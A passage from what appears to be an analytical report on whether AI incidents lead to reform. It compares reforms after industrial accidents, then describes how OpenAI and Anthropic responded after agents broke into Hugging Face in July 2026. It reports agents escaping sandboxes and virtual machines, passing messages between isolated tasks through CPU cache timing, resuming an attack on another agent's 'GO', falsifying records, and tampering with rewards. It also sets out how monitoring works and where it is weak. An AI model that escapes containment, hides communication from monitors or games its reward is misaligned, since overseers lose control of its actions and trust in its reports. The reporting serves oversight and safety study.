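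Alignment researchers would rank the escape first by a wide margin. They would learn little from the crash about whether models can hide lasting aims, because falsifying records to improve a score is a familiar trained habit. The escape would be direct evidence that a model had hidden such an aim. It is also the case in which the company could act immediately, without waiting for a law, but would have to give up revenue even though nobody had been hurt.

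The order of the two events could matter as much as their severity. If the crash came first, most people would probably remember it as a railway accident. If the escape came first, investigators would have a reason to ask why the agent falsified its entries, and reformers would have had time to draft a bill before the 64 deaths led legislators to support one.

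## How other industries changed after accidents

The table compares accidents in five other industries by how long the main reform took, who enforced it and what happened to safety afterwards.

| Accident | Main reform | Delay | Who enforced it | Safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant, 1979 | An inspection institute run by the operators | 9 months | Fellow operators, with a regulator and an insurer behind them | Significant events per reactor fell from almost 2.5 in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007 |
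| Bhopal chemical leak, 1984 | Responsible Care, a voluntary code, in the US | Nearly 5 years | At first, nobody outside the companies | Studies disagree |
| BP's Grangemouth refinery, 2000 | Promises to learn from the accidents | Months | BP itself | An explosion at another BP refinery killed 15 people in 2005 |
| US stock market "flash crash", 2010 | Automatic pauses in trading of single shares | 5 weeks | The market regulator and the exchanges | The pauses worked, but caused trouble of their own in 2015 |
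| Automated cars: Uber, 2018, and Cruise, 2023 | Suspension of the company's tests or permits | 8 days and 22 days | State governments | No clean before-and-after figure |

The number of deaths is a poor guide to the speed of reform. Bhopal killed thousands of people but led to the slowest reform in the table, slower than the reform after the flash crash, which killed nobody. However, the Bhopal leak happened in India, and the reform was American.

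### Why nuclear operators policed one another

The accident at Three Mile Island released very little radiation. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, about 140,000 people still left the area, and a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant had opened 12 days before the accident. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

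Nuclear operators changed their practices because an accident at one company could ruin them all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The blogger Devanney also points to the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, under which the operators in effect insured one another.

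An example with invented numbers shows why the utilities needed inspections as well as good intentions. Suppose each of 26 utilities can spend $30 million on an upgrade that lowers its chance of a serious accident by 1 in 1,000. An accident would cost the utility responsible $5 billion and each of the others $2 billion. The upgrade is worth only $5 million to the utility that pays for it, so none would buy it alone. If all 26 buy it, each gains $5 million from its own upgrade and $50 million from the other 25. But a utility that secretly skipped its upgrade would save $30 million and lose only $5 million, so an agreement to upgrade would last only if someone inspected the plants.

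INPO inspects nuclear plants regularly. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how these inspections worked at the time. A team of about 20 people inspected each of 66 sites every two years, and each inspection took five to six weeks. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. INPO paid industry salaries, so it didn't lose its experts to the companies it inspected.

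INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and read out every grade, and an executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown. The industry's insurer also saw the grades and charged well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally strict oversight elsewhere, and none ever tried.

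INPO took years to gain this authority. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down, and INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, nine years after INPO's founding.

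The NRC's *Trends in Nuclear Plant Performance* shows that significant events fell from almost 2.5 per reactor in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, a drop of 96 per cent, or about 14 per cent a year. But the series starts six years after the accident, so it can't show the trend before the accident. The NRC also made changes, such as placing at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and nobody has cleanly separated their effect from INPO's.

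Critics doubt how thorough the reform was. After a two-year investigation, the watchdog group POGO concluded in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999) that the NRC had let significant safety problems persist for nearly twenty years. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them. The arrangement may also be weakening. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, though the NRC's chair calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

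The accident at Three Mile Island may not be what stopped the construction of new reactors, though people who are hopeful about AI regulation assume it was. Utilities cancelled many projects in the early 1980s, and the NRC approved no new ones until 2012, but cancellations had begun in the mid-1970s, when growth in demand for electricity slowed.

### A voluntary code without penalties

Chemical companies were also harmed by one another's accidents. Barnett and King found that before Bhopal, an average accident at one company lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. After Bhopal, the drop was about 1.1 per cent.

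The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985 and in the United States in October 1989. Every member of the main American trade association had to adopt it. The programme had ten principles and six codes with over 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results, so a company that had promised to reduce waste could satisfy the code by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member described the approach as persuasion without force.

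*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the program's members became cleaner. It used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. It compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

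Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. A poor performer could join to look respectable, then fill in the forms without paying for improvements. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so it is safer to conclude that the programme did no measurable good than that it did harm. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, which a trade association could easily have presented as a success for its code.

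But after Responsible Care began, the losses that one company's accident caused other companies became negligible. One interpretation is that the programme repaired the industry's reputation without changing its conduct. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people believe, whereas a fishermen's union can't restore a shrinking stock of fish that way.

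The other interpretation is that investors were right to worry less. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, looked at accidents instead of emissions and found that membership cut them by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66, or about 15 per cent if the starting rate was the same in both. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both methods found a reduction. Membership may affect accidents and routine emissions differently, because an explosion, unlike a legal discharge, damages the company's own plant.

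The association later tightened the programme. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that it added outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and that later research suggests this helped with toxic chemicals. But in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found that the certification that became mandatory in 2005 had no statistically significant effect on accidents. An outside auditor is evidently not enough by itself, and INPO's inspectors also had the backing of a regulator, an insurer and many chief executives.

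Congress also regulated the industry. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes a provision of the Clean Air Act that requires companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophic accident might happen and carry out a plan to prevent one. The provision has much in common with Responsible Care, but it is legally binding.

### Where a regulator could act at once

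On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators found that one large automated order to sell futures contracts started the crash and that other trading programs then amplified it. The futures market began to recover after trading in it paused automatically for five seconds.

Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission approved similar pauses for individual shares, which would stop trading for five minutes if a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. The regulator could act quickly because the tool already existed and it had power over every exchange. The pauses also worked without anyone understanding the trading programs, since they only had to detect that prices were moving too fast. A more refined system replaced them from 2013. It created a new problem on 24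 August 2015, when it stopped trading nearly 1,300 times and made some investment funds harder to price.

After a fatal crash involving automated driving, regulators acted quickly against one company but slowly on the industry. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Uber stopped testing immediately, and eight days later the governor suspended its right to test in the state. By December Uber was testing again in Pittsburgh. The federal road safety regulator did not order companies to report crashes involving automated driving until June 2021.

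In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of 2024. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded. California punished only Cruise, so the accident did not threaten Waymo in the way that an accident at one nuclear utility threatened the others.

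### An accident that changed little

In 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three dangerous accidents within two weeks: a power failure, a burst steam main and a fire. British inspectors blamed weak safety management, and BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from the accidents.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that in 2002 BP had considered removing the outdated equipment that caused the blast, but kept it, partly to save money. BP had also set targets for budget cuts of 25 per cent in 1999 and again in 2005. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded that BP had missed its chance after Grangemouth to make changes across the company. In 2006 a corroded BP pipeline leaked over 200,000 gallons of oil in Alaska. In 2010 the Deepwater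 Horizon rig, which was drilling a BP well, exploded and killed 11 people.

BP measured safety throughout, but mostly by counting injuries to individual workers, such as slips and sprains. It reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, but injury counts were little help in judging whether a refinery might explode. Nobody outside the company had the power to make it apply the lessons of Grangemouth, its Scottish refinery, in Texas. BP's competitors had no reason to press it either, because Grangemouth had not hurt them.

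### When accidents led to treaties

The Option Space asked a narrower question, whether warning shots lead to international agreements. It chose cases that were well documented, had a clear beginning and end, came up often in discussions of AI governance and differed in how much cooperation followed. The four main ones were Three Mile Island, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, the hole in the ozone layer and COVID-19. From them it drew five conditions:

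- an existing institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring countries together
- clear evidence of the cause
- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a remedy that is ready to use.

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Fallout from the Soviet plant reached much of Europe in April 1986, and Swedish nuclear workers detected it before the Soviet government acknowledged the accident. Within five months, countries had agreed on two binding conventions, one on early notification and one on assistance. According to *The Option Space*, this would have taken far longer without the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had the Soviet Union as a member and could draft a treaty itself.

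The response to ozone depletion was slower than its reputation suggests. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and the industry lobbied successfully against rules for ten years. By the time scientists found the ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations had a negotiating framework and DuPont, a major producer, had developed profitable substitutes. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. COVID-19 did far more damage than ozone depletion, but people disputed its origin and governments put their own citizens first. The pandemic treaty took over three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and doesn't include the United States.

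Three Mile Island produced no treaty because the harm stayed in one country. Its main international effect came after Chernobyl, when nuclear operators around the world formed an association modelled on INPO, so an institution created after the smaller accident spread after the larger one. This may be the study's most useful finding for AI, since level 2 failures are already happening but level 3 failures are not.

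The five conditions are weakly tested. Each is yes-or-no, so they can combine in 32 ways, and four cases can't show which conditions matter. The Option Space also chose them after it knew the outcomes. One of its own examples, the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan, fits awkwardly. The agency existed, the cause was clear and the accident received the highest severity rating, yet countries agreed only to a non-binding plan. The newsletter fairly describes its findings as a rough map, not a predictive model.

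### Forgotten accidents

People remember accidents partly because reform followed, so a list of famous ones makes reform look more likely than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 serious accidents lead to reform, and people remember 90 per cent of those 20 but only 15 per cent of the other 80. They then remember 30 accidents, 18 of which led to reform, so reform seems to follow 60 per cent of accidents instead of 20 per cent. The Option Space includes cases with different outcomes by design, but they all come from those that people in AI governance already discuss, so its sample has the same problem.

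Two gas leaks on North Sea oil platforms ended differently largely because of luck, and only the deadly one is well known. In 1988, a leak on Piper Alpha led to explosions that killed 167 people. In November 2003, a gas line broke on BP's Forties Alpha and flooded the platform with methane, but the day was windy and nothing ignited the gas. BP admitted that it had allowed pipes to corrode and paid a fine of $290,000.

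Some of the improvement after a famous accident would have happened anyway. US airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, even though they were flying 10 to 20 times as much. Accidents per flight fell by roughly 9 to 11 per cent a year for 36 years, which is too long for any single crash to explain. The nuclear industry improved faster, at 14 per cent a year, but the difference is too small to show that Three Mile Island was the reason. The comparison is also loose, because the two industries' figures measure different things.

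Selection bias makes reform after an accident look more likely than it is, so these cases are a poor basis for estimating its probability. They are still evidence of reform's limits. If even the best-known reforms were slow, narrow or dependent on penalties, lesser-known ones were probably no better.

### What carries over to AI

AI differs from these industries in ways that mostly make reform harder. INPO needed nine years to establish its authority, and a similar body for AI might spend its early years writing standards for models that nobody uses any more. A company can also copy a model to another country in hours, which is impossible with a reactor. But harm that crosses borders gives governments a reason to cooperate.

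Rivalry is a bigger obstacle. King and Lenox note that INPO had few members, that regulation limited economic competition between them, and that the NRC could punish members that cheated. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because they used varied technology and kept it secret from one another. Frontier labs are few, like the nuclear utilities, but they are as secretive as the oil companies. They also compete for the same customers, so a lab might gain from a rival's accident, as Waymo could from Cruise's.

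One company's failure can hurt its competitors. Barnett and King cite an older study of car recalls, which found that when Ford or Chrysler issued a recall, General Motors lost more market value than the company recalling its cars. AI companies will be more likely to police one another if customers and governments blame the whole industry for a failure, rather than only the company responsible. A law that punishes only the guilty company is fairer, but it gives companies less reason to inspect one another.

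The case for outsiders who can penalise a company holds up best against these objections. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation requires "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company's performance and have no stake in making it look good. The US Navy set up a similar check within its own organisation. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy took 54 days to create a safety programme in which the managers responsible for cost and schedule could choose only from designs that a separate technical authority had approved. The Navy had been losing a submarine to non-combat causes about every three years, and by 2011 it had lost none that the programme had certified. Better technology must explain part of this improvement. The Navy also had no competitors, so AI companies would probably need outside pressure more than it did.

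Having a remedy ready also matters for AI, perhaps more than in other industries because AI changes so fast. Regulators approved trading pauses in five weeks because exchanges already knew how to pause. An equivalent for AI would be a tested way to stop a company's agents when an agreed trigger is met, without needing to know why they are misbehaving. The trading pauses of 2015 show why the tests should cover side effects, since stopping thousands of agents halfway through their work could also do damage.

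After an accident, an industry is likely to fix only the part of its operations where the accident happened. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Congress passed a new law and Exxon rebuilt its safety system. Tanker transport became safer, but the oil spill commission found that too few of the lessons were applied to deepwater drilling. An AI company may be making the same mistake if it secures only the software its agents escaped through.

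BP's experience suggests how such a company could fail to notice. Its injury count was accurate and improving, but it measured the wrong danger. A lab that tracks how many sandbox escapes it blocks each month could also report steady progress while giving its agents access to more systems outside the sandbox.

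## What AI companies changed after July 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI repaired the software its agents had escaped through and made broader changes. By mid-November it was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools and had cut off models in training from the live internet. It had also paused training twice and was holding back a new model. Anthropic paused some of its tests and training. The security measures have lasted so far, but most of the pauses ended within weeks.

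It is harder to say how much of this the break-in caused, because OpenAI was developing its most capable hacking model at the same time and Anthropic had started tightening its security in April.

### Where the companies stood before July

In February 2026, five months before the break-in, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Part of Anthropic's reasoning concerned what happens when one developer pauses alone, the same competitive problem that sceptics of warning shots raise. The commitment was never very firm, since Anthropic could always revise the policy, but dropping it made it easier for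 the company to continue training.

Stopping, patching and restarting a model was not new for OpenAI. After smaller incidents, it had suspended a model built for long-running tasks and later restored it.

Both companies also had some monitoring and outside scrutiny. Before OpenAI expanded its monitoring system, researchers estimated, 75 to 94 per cent of the internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring with the company's cooperation.

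Anthropic's biggest effort began well before July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and software in which a model practises) for about a month in April, and found problems in over 10 per cent of the environments. That month it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the reassignment alongside the pauses that followed the summer's incidents, but the reassignment can't have been a response to those incidents because it began in April.

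### What changed and what remains in force

| Company | Change | When | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | July | Restarted one workload at a time |
| OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in July and August | Ended |
| OpenAI | Held its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Ended |
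| OpenAI | Delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | August | Ended with the launch on 3 September |
| OpenAI | Required monitoring of tool use, with a 30-minute rule for severe alerts | August | In force and extended by 18 November |
| OpenAI | Paused training and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Ended |
| OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Still held back on 18 November |
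| OpenAI | Removed live internet access from frontier training | By September, tightened since | In force on 18 November |
| OpenAI | Admitted researchers from four outside organisations | Agreements announced 16 November | Pilots |
| Anthropic | Paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models | August | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in August | Most resumed by 31 August, some still paused then |
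| Anthropic | Limited its newest models' access to the live internet | Early October | In force on 23 October |

### Pauses and delays

OpenAI's first pause, immediately after the incident, was broad but short. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack.

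The two-week training pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. On 1 September the company was still holding some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

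Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. The same article lists several people in safety or ethics roles who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. It also warns that market pressure would partly determine how long the caution lasted.

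The changes were first tested on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, when a research model got past its network isolation. OpenAI then stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. This pause and the summer one total 25 days, though they covered different work.

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still names it as a model the company is holding back. This is the strongest sign that the caution outlasted the summer, because OpenAI gave up revenue over the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities.

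The delay to GPT-6 Astra is harder to measure. OpenAI said on 7 August that it was slowing the model's development, then released it 27 days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run yet. OpenAI had not given a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't tell whether the launch slipped by a month or hardly at all.

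### Monitoring and containment

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and read the model's actions and available reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is severe, staff from the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

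An hour could therefore pass between detecting an attack and stopping it. That would have been fast enough in July, when the takeover of Hugging Face's clusters took almost 13 hours, but it might be too slow for a quicker attack.

The rule also depends on people following it. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own account leaves it to the responders and describes fully automatic shutdown as a later goal. This matters because on-call staff let the July test continue after an alert in June. Anthropic's reviewers similarly sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

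Since August, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At 20 per cent, OpenAI would spend $15 million on monitoring for every $75 million it spent running the models, and unlike the investigation, monitoring is an ongoing expense.

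OpenAI could introduce monitoring quickly because it already had most of the technology. The company believes the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied them to the test. In other industries, too, reforms came fastest when a tested remedy was already available.

OpenAI took longer to get containment right. After July it cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. After the September escape, it had teams of its own agents look for weaknesses. They found flaws in almost all the services still connected, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents escaped from virtual machines, the software that separates a task from the computer running it. Others sent messages between isolated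 tasks by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect could still exist. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an "offline world" for training, where agents practise on saved copies of web pages. The September model had escaped from an early version of this environment, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), so removing internet access did not by itself solve the problem.

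Anthropic took a similar approach at a smaller scale. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* reports, citing TechCrunch, that Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement.

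Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber tests without internet access by default and to check that each task is solvable. It asked them to write boundaries as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet. The prompts in Anthropic's July cases had instead told the model that there was no internet. The company's post says that outside cyber tests have resumed under these practices, although Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had given no date for restarting them.

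Better containment may help only for a limited time. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra as calling an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) accepts that companies locked their systems down quickly, but argues that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. Offline training protects only the training stage. Once customers use an agent, it needs access to real websites and files, and OpenAI says the company then relies more on the model's alignment.

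### Changes to training

To discourage agents from persisting with impossible tasks, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. During the break-in, one agent paused because it had doubts about attacking Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

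To check for progress, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added surrounding security systems as bait, which a model could attack instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these systems in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original set-up, while Astra never did.

The result is encouraging, but the test closely resembles the incident OpenAI was trying to prevent. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed unrequested attacks far more often than Sol, so OpenAI may have fixed the July behaviour but not the wider tendency.

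In an experiment relevant to the cause, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model could cheat. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face break-in and the AISI incidents, with another language model making up the results of every action. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much in the cyber simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

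OpenAI's explanation of the July attack lacked this kind of comparison. The comparison supports the claim that rewarding cheating in training can lead to attacks on outside systems, although the researchers chose environments that were especially easy to cheat in. Anthropic also suggests its spring clean-up prevented worse incidents. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for the company, and Anthropic itself says cheating is not the only cause of misalignment.

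OpenAI has also changed how it decides whether training can continue. In August it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would be modeled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, which aviation and nuclear power already use. OpenAI called such safety cases an aspiration at the time, but by 18 November it said that it had introduced them and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The weak point is who judges the safety cases, since OpenAI says only that its internal advisory group "may" review these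 decisions, with oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### Letters, pledges and outside evaluators

In July some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", which called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic distinguishes pacing by a single company from pacing across the whole field. It says it puts safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, and that it wants a lawful, verifiable mechanism for the field to agree on rules that stop companies from racing one another. This is compatible with its February policy change, because supporting a coordinated slowdown doesn't commit a company to slowing down alone.

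In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators without waiting for other companies to do so. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* describes his pledge as giving evaluators access similar to that of employees.

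OpenAI had already brought in the security company CrowdStrike early in its response to the break-in, according to OpenAI (2026). Separately, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several flaws. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to the article.

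The new agreements are much larger. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them.
- Goodfire is examining what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR is looking for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests might miss, and assessing whether its monitoring would catch such behaviour.
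- Transluce is reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists a team of six people for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with six person-weeks for the two researchers who tested the monitoring in the summer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

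But Apollo has less access than Altman promised. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and can talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain the limits it worked under, but OpenAI can restrict the supporting evidence. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell who is right if OpenAI disputes a problem that Apollo reports.

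Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for acting at all and for its choice of organisations, but concludes that the agreements don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge, which he reads as a possible retreat. He seems right that the agreements fall short of the pledge. An ordinary employee can follow an unexpected lead by asking a colleague, whereas Apollo has to send follow-up questions about confidential material through the company. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge, but it had not done so by late November.

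### How much the break-in caused

The best evidence that the break-in changed OpenAI's behaviour is its different responses to two similar events. In May, agents in training reached the internet, but the runs continued and the public learned of it only in late August. When a research model in training also reached the internet in September, OpenAI stopped all its frontier training and told the public within the month. The September escape did little harm, so its severity can't explain the stronger response.

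The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI's models were more capable at hacking by September and journalists were watching the company closely. However, the break-in had caused much of that attention.

OpenAI attributes other changes to both the break-in and the hacking ability of Astra, a model that was not involved in the attack. It says each made stronger safeguards urgent. OpenAI's existing policy already required stronger safeguards for a model at Astra's level, so the company would probably have delayed parts of Astra's development even without the break-in. It began monitoring all of Astra's tool use on 7 August, the day it decided that the model might have reached that level. But nothing about Astra explains why OpenAI extended monitoring to ordinary tests of older models such as Sol.

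The break-in could deserve more credit for one change than for another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it raised the chance that OpenAI would delay Astra from 70 to 95 per cent. It would then account for 25 of the 95 points, or about a quarter. If it raised the chance that OpenAI would monitor its research tests from 20 to 95 per cent, it would account for about four-fifths.

Several other changes were already under way. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, which must have started before July. METR and Redwood began testing OpenAI's monitoring on 21 July, one day after OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face, so the three organisations had presumably arranged the test earlier.

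The break-in also affected Anthropic, which says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that uncovered its own incidents and showed that it needed to strengthen the sandbox itself. Without that disclosure, Anthropic would probably still have changed its outside cyber tests, because AISI reported Mythos 5's actions on 4 August, but it would have known about only one of the two sets of failures.

Google and Meta can't serve as a comparison group, because their models had incidents too and both companies learned of the Hugging Face break-in when everyone else did. No frontier lab can therefore be used to see what the industry would have done without the break-in. Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic also don't show that Google and Meta changed as much.

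### Cost, verification and durability

| Kind of change | Cost to the company | What outsiders can check | Durability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and monitoring | Engineering time and about 20% extra computing where OpenAI monitors | Little without access to internal systems | In force and wider than in August |
| Training | Research time and stricter checks on training tasks | Behaviour of released models | Continuing, with mixed test results |
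| Slower development | Delayed research and revenue | Release dates, but rarely training pauses | Mostly over, except GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Outside scrutiny | Staff time and the risk of leaks | Assessors' published findings and stated limits | Too new to judge |

The changes that take the fewest resources to maintain have not necessarily lasted longest. OpenAI has extended its monitoring even though it uses computing power every day. This is partly because a company can still train and sell a model it monitors, but not one it has paused, so competition puts less pressure on it to drop monitoring than to end a pause.

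Disclosure has also increased. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those organisations can check at least part of what OpenAI told them against their own records, but no one outside the company can check a training pause in this way.

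OpenAI decided for itself when to restart training in August and October, and it will also decide when models in training can use the live internet again. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will wait until better safeguards "justify broader internet access" but has not explained what those safeguards would be. Without a published standard, an outsider who sees the restriction lifted won't know whether the safeguards improved or OpenAI decided not to wait for them.

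## What governments did after July 2026

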